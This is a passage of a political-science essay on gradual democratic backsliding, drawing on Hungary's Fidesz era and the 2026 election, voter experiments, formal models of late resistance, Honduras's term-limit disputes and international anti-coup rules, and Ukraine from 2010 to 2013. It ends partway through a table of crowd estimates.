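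Withholding EU funds was quicker, because it did not require unanimity. In December 2022, more than twelve years after Fidesz won its first supermajority, the member states suspended about €6.3 billion under a new regulation that ties EU funds to the rule of law. A year later the Commission concluded that Hungary had met its conditions on judicial independence and released about €10.2 billion from other funds. It did so the day before a summit at which EU leaders needed Orbán not to block membership talks with Ukraine. The European Parliament sued the Commission over the decision.

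Haggard and Kaufman say that the governments of Hungary and Poland skilfully used ambiguity to block European censure. This is surely part of the explanation, but it can't be most of it after 2013, because by then the European Parliament had said publicly that the measures formed a pattern. The member states lacked a suitable penalty, disagreed about whether to use the one they had, and often needed Orbán's vote on something else. Better detection would not have solved any of these problems.

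### Did Hungarians simply want this?

Fidesz's defenders say resistance was weak because most voters supported the party. In 2010 it won a majority of votes against a discredited Socialist government. In 2022 it won 54%, at the time the highest share for any party since 1990, against an alliance of most of the opposition. If these voters knew what Orbán was doing and approved, the weak resistance can be explained without his having moved in small steps.

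Critics can reply that Fidesz also kept its two-thirds majority in 2014, when most voters chose other parties. Later results are harder to interpret because people voted after years of one-sided broadcasting and state-funded campaigning, and nobody knows how they would have voted otherwise. Scheppele argues that, however many people voted for Fidesz, today's majority has no right to stop a later majority from replacing it, so a leader's popularity cannot justify changes that make him hard to remove.

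That is a persuasive argument about legitimacy, but it doesn't explain why so few people resisted. In 2010, before Fidesz could tilt elections in its favor, it had real support and the opposition was in disarray. So we can't tell from Hungary how much the small steps mattered on their own. Orbán might have met little resistance even if he had made all his changes in a month.

### The election of April 2026

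Laebens had counted Hungary among the lasting takeovers, but Orbán's Fidesz party lost the election of 12 April 2026, and he conceded that night. Péter Magyar's Tisza party won 53.2% of the vote and 141 of the 199 seats, while Fidesz won 38.6% and 52 seats, according to Political Capital's *Hungarian Citizen Election Report* (2026). Turnout was a record 79.6%, nine or ten points higher than in 2022.

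The observers praised the conduct of election day, but ODIHR concluded that there had been "no level playing field". Fidesz had removed the limits on campaign spending in 2025, and government mailings and billboards repeated its slogans. Hispán reports that on the main public news channel, the government and Fidesz together got about 65% of news airtime, mostly neutral or positive in tone, while Tisza got about 29%, mostly negative.

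Magyar was an insider, the former husband of Orbán's justice minister. He broke with the government in February 2024, after the public learned that the president had pardoned a man convicted in a child abuse case. The scandal hurt Fidesz, which had campaigned on family values. High inflation, a stagnant economy and worsening public services also hurt it, and Tisza campaigned on these and on corruption. Magyar spoke in person around the country and used his own videos to get around the broadcasters. Fidesz politicians posted much more on social media than Tisza's candidates but got fewer reactions.

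Most of the other opposition parties stood aside, and only five national lists competed, the fewest since 1990. The Socialists, who had governed for much of the period before 2010, withdrew in February, saying that the electoral system amounted to legalised cheating and that only unity behind the strongest challenger could beat it. Similarly, the political scientist Javier Corrales says in Gultasli's interview *Prof. Corrales* that oppositions who defeat such leaders nearly always bring out many new voters and overcome their tendency to split. But most of the Hungarian opposition had united in 2022 too, and lost badly. Unity may have been necessary, but voters also had to be unhappy with the government and have someone they trusted more.

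Before the vote, analysts estimated that Tisza would need a national lead of three to five points to win a majority of seats. It led by more than 14. The tilt towards Fidesz might have saved it in a close race, but was too small to overcome that lead. Once Tisza was ahead, the rules favoured it. Its 53% of the vote gave it 71% of the seats, enough to rewrite the constitution. In 2010, the same share had given Fidesz 68%.

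### What the captured institutions have done since

Orbán's appointees did not stop the transfer of power. President Tamás Sulyok, whom Fidesz's majority had elected in 2024, proposed Magyar as prime minister, and parliament voted him in on 9 May. But Sulyok refused to resign when Magyar demanded it. Magyar set a deadline of 31 May and then announced that he would change the constitution (Mediafax's *Magyar*, 2026). Sulyok asked the Constitutional Court to interpret the constitution. In June the court dropped the case because seven judges had declared a personal interest and the others could not rule on it (ma.hu's *HVG*, 2026).

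On 13 July parliament passed the amendment by 139 votes to 6, with Fidesz boycotting the vote. The amendment ended Sulyok's term on the ground that society had lost confidence in him. Magyar had warned that Sulyok would face impeachment if he refused to sign, and Sulyok signed within days, according to Lidovky.cz's *Maďarský prezident podepsal svůj konec ve funkci* (2026). The amendment also removed Péter Polt, the president of the Constitutional Court and for many years Orbán's chief prosecutor, along with the court's judges over 70. It limited members of parliament to 12 years in office, which prevents more than half of the current Fidesz members from standing again.

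Fidesz objected that the government could now dismiss any public official at will. András Baka, whose term as head of the supreme court Fidesz had cut short when it brought in the new constitution, was a more sympathetic critic. He fully supported Sulyok's removal, saying that a regime designed to survive an election defeat is very hard to dismantle, but he opposed the 12-year limit because it restricts whom people may vote for (Cumhuriyet, *Macaristan Parlamentosu'ndan tarihi karar*, 2026). Jaraczewski (2026), in *Magyar's Rule of Law Chainsaw Risks Cutting Down the Roots*, calls the dismissals perilous but necessary.

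Magyar's amendment looks much like Orbán's early ones. In both cases, one party used a two-thirds majority to remove officials who could obstruct it, and judges lost their posts because of their age. Scheppele's warning sign, a sustained attack on the institutions that check a leader, seems at first glance to apply to Magyar too, but some of the changes limit his own government, notably one that lets the Constitutional Court review budget laws again. How effective that review will be depends on whom his majority chooses to replace Polt and the other judges.

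## Voter experiments: what citizens forgive and why

We can't tell from Hungary's election results how many Fidesz voters approved of what Orbán did to the courts, how many disliked it but disliked the opposition more, and how many barely knew about it. Political scientists try to separate these reasons by inventing politicians and asking people to vote on them.

### How many voters punish their own side

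In a *candidate-choice experiment*, respondents choose between pairs of invented candidates whose characteristics vary at random. For *Democracy in America?*, Graham and Svolik (2020) surveyed 1,691 American voters in August and September 2018. Each respondent made 16 choices between two candidates for a state legislature, who differed in age, gender, race, profession, experience, party and policies. In seven of the choices, one candidate had also taken an undemocratic position, for instance by supporting fewer polling stations in areas that favoured the other party. The rival had done something routine, such as serving on the committee that sets the legislature's schedule. Because they assigned the undemocratic position at random, Graham and Svolik could measure how many votes a candidate lost by taking it.

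On average, an undemocratic position cut a candidate's vote share from 50% to 38.3%, enough to lose almost any election. But that average includes many unusual pairings, such as two candidates from the same party. In pairings that resembled real elections, the loss was only 3.5 percentage points.

Party loyalty explains much of this. When the candidates came from different parties and neither had taken an undemocratic position, 63.1% of respondents chose their own party's candidate. That share fell to 54.8% when their own party's candidate had taken one, so about 13% of the people who would otherwise have backed their party switched sides. Respondents were much harder on the other party. About 34% of those who would otherwise have crossed over to its candidate changed their minds when that candidate took an undemocratic position.

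Graham and Svolik explain the results with a simple model. Suppose a voter's favourite policy is *v* and a candidate offers *c*. The voter's payoff from that candidate is

−*a*(*v* − *c*)² − *dM*

where *a* is how much the voter cares about policy, *d* is how much the voter cares about democracy, and *M* is 1 if the candidate has taken an undemocratic position and 0 otherwise. Voters near the middle will pick the more democratic candidate, whichever side that candidate is on. On the policy scale they occupy a band of width *d*/(*aD*), where *D* is the distance between the two platforms. If the candidates move twice as far apart, the band becomes half as wide. Voters outside it still care about democracy, but they would have to give up too much policy to protect it. In the experiment, respondents who saw little difference between the candidates' policies punished the undemocratic one about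 four times as heavily as those who strongly preferred one candidate's policies.

People will trade democracy for economic security as well as for policy. Nisbet and Mortenson asked more than 600 US residents to weigh democratic principles against economic security. Support for the principles fell substantially when economic hardship was at stake, according to Northwestern University's *financial interests trump democracy* (2026).

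### Forgiving a violation or failing to see one

In Graham and Svolik's model, voters recognise a violation and decide to put up with it. Krishnarajan (2023), in *Rationalizing Democracy*, proposes that many people avoid this uncomfortable choice by changing their idea of what is democratic. They see nothing undemocratic in a politician breaking democratic rules to advance a policy they want, but do find something undemocratic when a politician follows the rules to advance a policy they dislike. According to DRG Links' *Trade-offs between democratic principles and instrumental gains*, a short summary of the study, he found this across 22 democracies and among people of all political leanings.

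Graham and Svolik have some evidence against this. One to three weeks before the experiment, they asked the same respondents to rate various political practices, and the vast majority correctly identified the undemocratic ones. But people may judge a practice differently once it is associated with a candidate they like, and the earlier ratings wouldn't reflect that change. Both accounts could easily be true of different voters, or of the same voter at different times.

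If supporters know that their leader has crossed a line, they might still turn on him when they would give up less by doing so, for example when a more acceptable rival appears. If they sincerely see no violation, they may be less likely to turn on him even then. An act can therefore be a bright line for a leader's opponents but barely count as a violation to his supporters, as in the polarised version of the ten-group example.

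Americans' views of their own democracy show a similar split. *Violence, redistricting, and democratic norms in Trump's America* (2025), a Bright Line Watch report, found that in September 2025 Republicans rated it at 58.5 out of 100 and Democrats at 43.6. This was the widest gap so far in Bright Line Watch's surveys, up from an earlier average of 8 points. Party loyalty may not explain the whole gap, because the two groups also follow different news and care about different things.

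### Small violations and flagrant ones

The results so far don't show that people react less to small or lawful-looking steps. Graham and Svolik's data offer a rough comparison, because some of their undemocratic positions could be legal. A candidate lost 10.6 points for supporting a redistricting plan that gave their party two extra seats, and 10.5 for saying that the governor should rule by executive order if the other party's legislators didn't cooperate. The losses were larger for open defiance, at 14.1 points for saying that the governor should ignore court rulings and 16.1 for wanting to prosecute journalists.

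The gaps are in the expected direction, but they are modest and the pattern has exceptions. The smallest loss, 10.2 points, was for proposing to ban a political group's rallies, which is an overt move. Respondents also punished tax convictions and extramarital affairs more than any of the undemocratic positions.

Yeung (2025), in *Dynamic Democratic Backsliding*, came closer to testing gradual steps. He had 4,234 Americans follow an invented governor who shared their policy views and, unless they were independents, their party. In the story, the governor took six actions, one every three months, and after each one respondents said whether they would vote to remove him in a recall election. Three versions of the governor took the same six undemocratic actions, either from mildest to worst, from worst to mildest, or in a mixed order. The mildest was barring election officials from accepting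 money from non-profit groups, and the worst was proposing to abolish the state's bipartisan election commission. A fourth version took six controversial actions that broke no democratic principle, such as vetoing a bill.

The order of the actions made a large difference to how soon respondents voted for removal. After one action, 52% of those whose governor started with the worst had voted for removal, compared with 30% of those whose governor started with the mildest. After two actions, the figures were about 68% and 46%. By the end, a little over 80% of each group had voted for removal at some point.

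This is the best experimental evidence that people resist later when a leader starts small, but the effect is narrower than it might seem. The mixed order worked about as well for the governor as steady escalation, which Yeung had expected to work best. A leader may therefore gain little from careful sequencing, as long as he doesn't open with his most alarming move. The actions were also fairly similar in severity. In an earlier survey, people had rated the mildest at 50 and the worst at 68 on a scale from 0 to 100, and none was anything like sending soldiers into parliament.

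In Yeung's experiment, the governor also never became harder to remove, so respondents could remove him as easily after the sixth action as after the first. A real governor who took over the election commission early might survive a later vote. A real leader would therefore want the delay that did little harm in the experiment.

His respondents seem much more willing to punish their own side than Graham and Svolik's were. The most likely reason is that they could remove a governor without electing anyone from the other party. They may also have taken a hypothetical recall vote lightly, since 60% of them voted at some point to remove even the governor who had broken no democratic principle.

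People may also be more alarmed by a politician's bad manners than by the danger he poses. *Do citizens care more about deliberative values than electoral democracy? (2026)*, a preprint not yet peer reviewed, covers 5,303 respondents in the United States, England, Germany and Italy. They disapproved significantly more of politicians who broke the norms of public argument than of politicians whose rhetoric undermined elections. If that holds up, people might worry less about a courteous leader who interferes with elections than about a rude one who doesn't.

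### Do these choices predict real votes?

The obvious criticism of all these experiments is that choosing between invented politicians has no consequences. Respondents may give the answer that sounds right, and they have no attachment to a governor they have just been introduced to. Yeung accepts that his experiment might therefore overstate people's willingness to punish a real politician.

Defenders of the method reply that asking people directly is worse, because nearly all Americans say they support democracy. A candidate-choice experiment makes respondents give something up, and it mixes the question with several others, so they are less likely to notice what the researchers want to know. A general tendency to give respectable answers should also affect all of Yeung's groups alike, so it would distort the overall level of punishment more than the differences between orders.

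A real election offers a partial check on the experiment. In May 2017, the day before Montana's special election for Congress, the Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, assaulted a reporter. Absentee voters had already cast their ballots, so Graham and Svolik compared how the Republican vote had changed since 2016 among absentee and election-day voters. Voters crossed party lines to punish him only in politically moderate precincts, and he won by 50.2% to 44.1%. This matches the experiment well, although attacking one reporter is not an attempt to take over the government.

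In *When Do Autocratizing Incumbents Lose Elections?*, Hern and Jacob studied 105 elections in which a leader or party that was eroding democracy sought re-election. The incumbents lost 41% of the elections in democracies and 16% in autocracies. For 51 of the elections, they also sorted the incumbents' tactics into subtle ones, such as packing a court or redrawing districts, and visible ones, such as jailing opponents or closing newspapers. Incumbents who used visible tactics were more likely to lose, mainly in democracies. The number of institutions incumbents attacked was not systematically linked to defeat.

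That supports the idea that lawful-looking steps provoke less resistance, but visible tactics also tend to be crueller. Voters who turn against a government that jails its critics may be reacting to the harm. They might react just as strongly to an equally harmful change in the law if they understood it. Leaders who already expect to lose may also be more likely to resort to open repression.

The experiments avoid both problems, but they can't measure whether people notice a violation, because every respondent reads a plain, neutral sentence about what the politician did. A Hungarian in 2010 had to learn about the new rules for nominating judges from the news, probably alongside the government's explanation of why they were needed. The experiments therefore probably understate how much a leader gains from obscure steps.

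### Three models of late resistance

Luo and Przeworski (2023), in *Democracy and its Vulnerabilities*, ask how a series of steps can lead to catastrophe when the people who will suffer do not react in time. In their model, which Grillo, Luo and colleagues (2024) review in *Theories of Democratic Backsliding*, a leader starts with no unfair advantage, and in each period he can raise the chance that he will stay in office even if voters want him out. Voters see him do this, but the current challenger may be worse. Removing the leader then means accepting worse government now in exchange for a free choice later.

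Democracy can fail in this model for two opposite reasons. If voters find the leader much more appealing than any likely replacement, they knowingly let him entrench himself. If they are determined to remove him whoever the challenger is, he would lose office even if he behaved well, so he has an incentive to rig the system. In an earlier version of the paper, Luo and Przeworski called these routes "populism" and "polarization". The leader deceives nobody in either case. Hungary in 2010 looks somewhat like the first, since many voters could see what Orbán was doing and still prefer him to the Socialists.

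Chiopris, Nalepa and Vanberg instead assume that voters are unsure what the leader wants. He might be an ideologue, who needs an institutional reform only to carry out his policies, or a closet autocrat, who will also use it to gain more power for himself. Voters tolerate larger reforms if they think closet autocrats are rare, or if they want big policy changes themselves.

Using the payoffs that Grillo and colleagues give, we can calculate the largest reform voters will accept when both kinds of leader propose the same one. It is twice the policy change voters want, divided by one plus the probability they assign to the leader being a closet autocrat. If voters want a change of 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, they accept a reform of up to 0.64 when they put that probability at 25%, and up to 0.5 when they put it at 60%. Both kinds of leader can then propose the largest acceptable reform, so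 voters can't tell from the proposal which kind they have, and they may later regret their choice. Orbán's enlargement of the Constitutional Court was ambiguous in this way.

Grillo and Prato's model predicts that a leader might do better to begin with an alarming attack on democratic norms and then back down. In the model, people judge what a leader does against what they expected of him. The attack makes them expect worse to follow, so when he does something milder they feel relieved and like him more. Voters who care more about democracy can even make such attacks more tempting, because they feel more relief when the leader backs down. The tactic works less well in a very polarised country, because voters there care more about policy than about democracy.

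The governor in Yeung's experiment who started with the worst action clearly didn't get the benefit this relief should have brought him. Many respondents had voted to remove him before he did anything milder. The test was imperfect, because this governor kept committing new violations instead of backing down, and Yeung didn't design the experiment to test any particular model. But the result suggests that the strategy is risky for a leader whom people can remove right after the first shock.

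### A worked example with ten steps

Suppose a leader takes ten steps. His opponents lose 3 units from each step, and they would lose 5 by resisting. No step is worth resisting on its own, because they would lose 5 to avoid losing 3. If they reason this way every time, they lose 30.

Sensible opponents would look ahead. Let *p* be the chance that the other nine steps will follow if they let the first one pass, and suppose that resisting now would certainly stop all ten. Resistance then saves them 3 + 27*p* on average, which is more than 5 if *p* is above 2/27, or about 7%. So even a one in ten chance that the leader means to go all the way is reason enough to resist.

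Now suppose resistance works only 30% of the time. Resisting then saves them 0.3 × (3 + 27*p*) on average, which is more than 5 only if *p* is above about 51%. Many reasonable people would not be that suspicious of a leader who had so far changed only one rule about judges. So small steps protect the leader mainly when people also doubt that resistance will work.

If he did all the damage at once, people who gave resistance a 30% chance of success would resist, because they would save 9 on average and give up 5. If they gave it a 10% chance, they would not resist, whether he did the damage all at once or in steps. Splitting the damage into steps therefore helps him most when resistance has a moderate chance of success.

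The table shows how sure opponents must be that all the remaining steps will follow before resistance is worth its cost.

| Chance that resistance works | At step 1 | At step 5 | At step 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7% | 13% | 67% |
| 50% | 26% | 47% | Never worth it |
| 30% | 51% | 91% | Never worth it |
| 20% | 81% | Never worth it | Never worth it |
| 10% | Never worth it | Never worth it | Never worth it |

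With each step, people learn more about the leader's intentions but have less left to save, so they can be too unsure to resist at the start and have too little to gain by the time they are sure. If resistance succeeds 30% of the time, it isn't worthwhile from the sixth step onwards, even for opponents who are certain that he will complete his power grab.

The example treats the opponents as a single person with a fixed chance of success. But that chance depends on how many others join, which is the coordination problem that South Koreans overcame in 2024. It also tends to fall as the leader captures courts and broadcasters, so opponents who wait may move down the table as well as to the right. But the example also assumes that earlier losses are permanent. Late resistance is worth much more if it can undo the leader's earlier steps, as Magyar's majority has been trying to do in Hungary.

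## Honduras, 2009 to 2017: sanctions for a coup, none for a court ruling

Foreign governments can also resist a power grab, and like citizens, they find it easier to act together when they agree on what counts as a violation. Many of them have written rules for coups in advance. Two disputes in Honduras over whether a president could stay in office tested those rules. In 2009 soldiers removed a president whose opponents suspected him of wanting to stay, and the Organization of American States (OAS) suspended the country within a week. In 2015 judges struck down the ban on re-election, and the OAS did not suspend Honduras when the sitting president went on to win a disputed second term.

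### The coup of June 2009

The Honduran constitution of 1982 limited presidents to a single four-year term and prohibited amending that limit. Under article 239, an official who tried to change the limit would lose office and could not hold office again for ten years (Landau 2015, *Honduras*).

President Manuel Zelaya wanted Hondurans to vote in November 2009 on whether to call an assembly to write a new constitution. He planned a non-binding poll for 28 June to ask whether they wanted that vote. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Honduran Political Crisis, June 2009-January 2010*, Zelaya said any changes would come after he had left office. Courts declared the poll illegal, but he pressed on, which fed rumours that he would dissolve Congress and call the assembly at once. When the head of the armed forces refused to help with the poll, Zelaya fired him and led a crowd to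 a military base to collect the ballots.

On the morning of the poll, soldiers arrested Zelaya and flew him to Costa Rica. Congress accepted a resignation letter that he called a forgery and replaced him with its own president, Roberto Micheletti, a member of Zelaya's party. Micheletti called this a constitutional succession. The Supreme Court said it had issued a warrant for Zelaya's arrest, but a warrant should have led to a trial, and the constitution forbids exiling any citizen. Landau, who advised the truth commission that later examined these events, concludes that both sides broke the constitution.

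Foreign governments agreed much faster than Hondurans did. On 1 July, the OAS's *Resolution on the Political Crisis in Honduras* (2009) gave diplomats 72 hours to restore Zelaya. On 4 July, 33 of the 34 members voted to suspend Honduras, according to The Himalayan Times' *Honduras expelled from OAS* (2009). The United States ended almost $36 million of $51 million in aid, according to the GAO's *Review of U.S. Response to the Honduran Political Crisis of 2009* (2011), an audit for Congress. International lenders withheld about $485 million, and Venezuela stopped supplying oil. No country recognised Micheletti's government. Inside Honduras, an October poll found that 42% of people regarded Zelaya as president and 36% regarded Micheletti as president.

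Even this pressure did not put Zelaya back in office. In October the two men signed an agreement that left the decision to Congress, which voted overwhelmingly against reinstating him in December. By then Porfirio Lobo had won the regularly scheduled presidential election in November. The United States resumed aid in March 2010, and the OAS suspension lasted about two years.

### The ruling of 2015 and the election of 2017

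In late 2012 Congress removed four of the five judges in the Supreme Court's Constitutional Chamber after they struck down a police law. Landau says Congress had no power to do this and gave itself the power afterwards. The president of Congress at the time was Juan Orlando Hernández of the National Party, who became president of Honduras in 2014.

A group of legislators, nearly all from the National Party, then asked the chamber to set aside the rules against promoting re-election, and a former president from the same party challenged the ban on re-election itself. On 22 April 2015 the judges ruled for them. Marsteintredet (2015), in *The Honduran Supreme Court Renders Inapplicable Unamendable Constitutional Provisions*, calls the decision unanimous, though Fox News' *Almost 6 years after coup, Honduras high court voids ban* reports that one of the five judges reversed his vote later that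 day. The judges reasoned that the ban violated free speech and voters' right to choose. They said it had once been reasonable, but that Honduran democracy was now stable enough to do without it. The ruling removed one of the world's strictest presidential term limits and left Honduras with none.

Landau finds the legal reasoning strikingly weak. Courts in several countries have struck down constitutional amendments that threatened a constitution's basic principles, but these judges struck down part of the original constitution. Marsteintredet sees less of a contradiction with 2009, because the truth commission had recommended removing the unamendable clauses. But the judges followed that advice selectively, lifting the protection for the re-election ban and leaving the other unamendable clauses in force.

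Hernández ran again in November 2017. The electoral tribunal gave him 42.95% of the vote and his main rival, Salvador Nasralla, 41.42%, a margin of 50,446 votes, according to JURIST's *Honduras electoral tribunal declares incumbent winner of presidential election* (2017). OAS observers reported that people had broken into the computer system and deliberately erased the traces, and that some ballot bags were open or missing votes. On 17 December the OAS Secretary General, Luis Almagro, said nobody could determine the winner with the necessary certainty, and called for a new election. Five days later the United States congratulated Hernández, while urging the tribunal to review any challenges. At least 17 people had died in the unrest by then (PBS's *U.S. recognizes disputed Honduras election results* (2017)). The OAS did not suspend Honduras. Hernández served a full second term, did not run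 for a third, and handed over power in January 2022 to Xiomara Castro, Zelaya's wife.

A milder reaction in 2015 was partly reasonable. Soldiers had forced an elected president out of the country in 2009, while the judges only allowed a president to stand again, and he still had to win. The reaction in 2017 is harder to defend, because the OAS's own observers could not say he had won. But the United States also had a different president by then, so the change in its policy may have had little to do with how lawful each event looked.

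### What triggers each rule, who decides, and how leaders avoid it

The OAS suspended Honduras under the Inter-American Democratic Charter, which its members adopted in 2001. The OAS charter distinguishes two kinds of violation. One is an "unconstitutional interruption of the democratic order". The other is an "unconstitutional alteration of the constitutional regime that seriously impairs the democratic order". Article 19 treats either as an obstacle to a government's participation in OAS bodies for as long as it lasts. But the procedures in the next two articles differ:

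- Article 20 covers an alteration. Any member state or the Secretary General can ask the Permanent Council, where each member has a representative, to assess the situation. The council can try diplomacy and, if that fails, call a special session of the General Assembly, which takes whatever decisions it "deems appropriate".
- Article 21 covers an interruption. If the special session finds that one has occurred and that diplomacy has failed, it must suspend the country by a vote of two thirds of the members.

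The OAS's *Suspension of the Right of Honduras to Participate* (2009) called the coup both an alteration and an interruption, so the distinction made no difference that year. It would have mattered in 2015, because only an interruption leads to suspension under article 21, and a court ruling is hard to describe as one. Critics would also have had to show that the change was unconstitutional, when the judges with the final say on the constitution had just approved it. A leader who controls the highest court can therefore avoid triggering article 21.

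The charter also lets the OAS help before a democracy breaks down, but only if the government requests help (article 17) or consents to it (article 18). These provisions can help a president who fears his generals, but they do little for judges or opposition parties who fear the president.

The African Union (AU) has broader rules. Its *African Charter on Democracy, Elections and Governance* (2007), in force since 2012, lists five unconstitutional ways to gain or keep power. Four are conspicuous: a coup, a mercenary intervention, a rebel takeover, and a government's refusal to leave after losing a free and fair election. The fifth is any amendment or revision of the constitution or legal instruments that infringes "the principles of democratic change of government". On its face, this covers a president who rewrites the constitution to stay in office.

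The member states on the AU's Peace and Security Council decide whether to suspend a country. They have to judge which amendments infringe those principles, and a president who has won a referendum can always say that his does not. In March 2020 President Alpha Condé of Guinea held a referendum on a new constitution, and in October he won a third term under it. The AU did not suspend Guinea until September 2021, within days of a coup against him. *Presidential Term Limits and the African Union*, a law journal article, argues that the AU should monitor such changes much more actively and proposes principles for judging them. Even the fifth trigger might not have covered Honduras, where the judges set the ban aside without amending anything.

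The US ban on aid after coups cannot apply to a president who overstays, because no head of government has been deposed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Coup-Related Restrictions in U.S. Foreign Aid Appropriations* (2025), section 7008 of the annual foreign aid legislation stops most aid to a government if a military coup or decree, or a coup in which the military plays a decisive role, has deposed a "duly elected" head of government.

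The State Department decides whether the facts meet this test, and has no deadline. In 2009 it called Zelaya's removal a coup but not a "military coup", partly because the legislature and courts had endorsed it. It cut the aid anyway as a matter of policy, which left it free to restart programmes when it chose. After soldiers removed Egypt's elected president in 2013, the department never issued a determination. After Niger's coup in 2010, it noted that the ousted president had extended his own rule, which suggested he no longer counted as duly elected. Soldiers can also press a leader to resign instead of removing him, as they did in Zimbabwe in 2017.

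### Do anti-coup rules deter coups?

Researchers cannot easily count the coups that officers decided against for fear of losing aid. The Congressional Research Service still lists section 7008's deterrent effect, and how to measure it, as questions for Congress to examine.

The evidence on what happens after a coup is better. In *Coups and Democracy* (2014), Nikolay Marinov and Hein Goemans found that most successful coups since 1991 had led to competitive elections, while most earlier ones had not. The countries most dependent on Western aid were the first to change, which fits the idea that foreign pressure shortens military rule. But Bermeo found that coupmakers or their favoured candidates often win these elections, so an election may not end their influence.

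Zhu compared the two kinds of power grab using Polity scores, which rate how democratic countries are. After coups, the scores fell sharply but typically returned to their earlier level within two years. After incumbents extended their time in office, the scores fell and were still down two years later. Rules that punish only coups therefore leave out the power grabs that were followed by longer-lasting declines. The comparison doesn't show that the rules caused the recovery after coups, because the data begin in 1950, decades before most of the rules existed. Many of the countries that recovered may also have returned only to a low score.

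Enforcement seems to have weakened, at least in Africa. The threat of losing aid did not stop coups in Mali, Guinea, Burkina Faso and Niger between 2020 and 2023, and Section 7008 now applies to all four. Neither the United States nor the AU treated Chad's 2021 military takeover as a coup that required penalties. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger left the West African bloc ECOWAS in January 2025 in response to its sanctions.

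AU rules bar people who carry out a coup from standing in the election meant to restore democracy, but the general who seized power in Gabon in 2023 stood in 2025 and won. In 2024 the United States used a new waiver for the first time, to give Gabon maritime security assistance, and it lifted its restriction after the election.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* suggests why penalties fade. Reversing a coup often requires quick and decisive action. Once the new rulers have consolidated their position, foreign governments have to choose between punishing them and keeping influence over them. Foreign governments face that choice from the start when a president extends his rule through the courts, because he is already in power and they already work with him.

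### Term limits in 2026

Freedom House's *Overstaying Their Welcome* (2026) counts at least 36 countries whose current leader has changed the rules to stay in power or benefited from such a change. In 2025, presidents in Cameroon, Chad, Côte d'Ivoire, Djibouti, El Salvador and Guinea-Bissau cleared the way for longer rule. Over 85% of the presidents trying to extend their rule govern countries that Freedom House rates Not Free, and the rest govern countries rated Partly Free.

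Freedom House takes this as a sign that the checks in democracies usually prevent such moves. That is plausible, but evading a term limit can itself lower a country's rating, so the ratings may make democracy look more protective than it is.

### Should the rules cover more than coups?

The narrow rules are defensible because governments can usually agree that soldiers have arrested a president, but would struggle to agree on which constitutional changes are undemocratic. Many democracies let presidents run again, and so did Honduras for much of its history, usually after a term out of office. The Carter Center, a US foundation that promotes democracy, observed that OAS members had made little use of even the existing charter and needed a common understanding of when it applied. If they suspended countries on disputed grounds, suspension might lose its force as a response to coups.

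A broad trigger can also become an excuse, as it did in Honduras. Article 239 punished even an attempt to change the term limit. Zelaya's opponents used it to justify removing him without a trial, although he had never admitted wanting to change the limit and his poll did not mention it. If an international rule had been similarly vague, they might have claimed that it obliged other governments to support them.

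A rule can cover lawful-looking changes without being vague. For example, governments could agree that no change to a term limit, whether made by a legislature, a referendum or a court, may benefit the president in office at the time. That rule would have covered the 2015 ruling that let Hernández stand again, but not Zelaya's poll, which did not change the term limit. It would sometimes deny voters a president they wanted to keep, and a leader could still get around it by postponing elections or ruling through a figurehead. To reduce the damage from a mistaken accusation, governments could first require a public review and impose suspension only if the president refused to comply.

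Leaving leaders who overstay their terms out of the rules may also encourage coups. Freedom House warns that forced changes to term limits can inspire officers to overthrow the leader, and the US reaction to Niger's 2010 coup gave such officers some reason to expect leniency. The Congressional Research Service raises the possibility of extending the aid restrictions to civilian leaders who bypass term limits. *H.R. 8595*, a 2026 House bill, repeats the existing trigger for those restrictions.

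Governments would still have to enforce a clearer rule, and they may not want to. In 2025, presidents in six countries removed obstacles to staying in power longer. Five of those countries belong to the AU, and their governments have little interest in a precedent that could be used against them. EU governments also failed to agree on a finding against Hungary long after the European Parliament had described the pattern.

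## Ukraine, 2010 to 2025: when repression and legal changes brought people out

On 1 October 2010, five years before Honduran judges let their president run again, Ukraine's Constitutional Court restored presidential powers that parliament had removed in 2004. The ruling benefited Viktor Yanukovych, who had become president that February, and few people protested. In November 2013 his riot police violently broke up a protest of several hundred people in Kyiv, and the next day perhaps 100,000 or more gathered in the city centre. Comparing reactions to one president avoids some of the problems of comparing countries, though much else changed in Ukraine during those three years.

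### Small crowds in 2010 and 2011

After the ruling, Yanukovych could dismiss the prime minister without consulting parliament, appoint the head of the security service and cancel government decisions. Kyiv Post's *Constitutional Court nixes 2004 changes* called this "a major power grab", and his main rival, Yulia Tymoshenko, called it a "usurpation of power".

It was easy to disagree with them. Tymoshenko and the previous president, Viktor Yushchenko, had each tried to restore a strong presidency themselves. Parliament had also broken the amendment rules when it changed the constitution in 2004, so the judges had a respectable legal argument. *Ukraine's Constitutional Court reinstates presidential system* (2010), published by the Warsaw research institute OSW, accepts that argument but concludes that the judges most likely ruled under pressure. Three judges seen as close to Yushchenko had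 recently resigned from the 18-member court. Freedom House (2011) objects that only parliament could amend the constitution. A citizen could reasonably have thought the ruling legally correct but bad for democracy, and would have had little idea how many others agreed.

Tymoshenko's arrest in August 2011 was much easier to notice. Her party announced open-ended protests, but according to UNHCR's *Ukraine Rejects Criticism of Tymoshenko Arrest*, no more than 200 people joined the pickets, and a rally in Kyiv drew barely 5,000 by the party's own count. In October a court sentenced her to seven years in prison and barred her from public office for three, as OSW's *Yulia Tymoshenko sentenced* (2011) reports.

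So people don't necessarily protest when they can see what a ruler has done. A prosecution leaves outsiders unsure whether the accused is guilty. The organisers were also short of money. Businessmen had fed and warmed the crowds of the Orange Revolution, the 2004 protests against a rigged election, but in 2011 some people who travelled to Kyiv did not have enough to eat.

But in November 2010, the month after the court ruling, thousands of entrepreneurs rallied across the country against a new tax code that would have ended generous tax breaks. Yanukovych vetoed it, according to The Moscow Times' *Yanukovych Vetoes Tax Code After Protests* (2010). So Ukrainians were not simply too tired or frightened to protest. As with Hungary's internet tax, people could work out what the law would cost them.

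### The beating of 30 November 2013

On 21 November 2013 the government announced that it would not sign an Association Agreement with the European Union. Students and opposition parties began to protest, and some camped on the Maidan, Kyiv's Independence Square. OSW's *The political crisis in Ukraine* (2013) says the protests were losing strength by the end of the month. At about 4 a.m. on 30 November, the Berkut, a special police force, attacked the people on the square. Human Rights Watch (2013) documented that riot police beat and injured many peaceful protesters.

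Estimates of the crowds differ greatly. The Independent's *Ukraine protests* gives two counts for the first Sunday rally, before the beating. Katchanovski's *Sizing up Ukraine's Euromaidan* estimates the 1 December crowd from a map of the occupied area, about 40,000 square metres, and a density of more than two people per square metre. Kyiv Post reported the estimates for 8 December.

| Sunday rally in Kyiv | Police or Interior Ministry | Other estimates |
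|---|---|---|
| 24 November | 23,000 | Opposition supporters: 110,000 |
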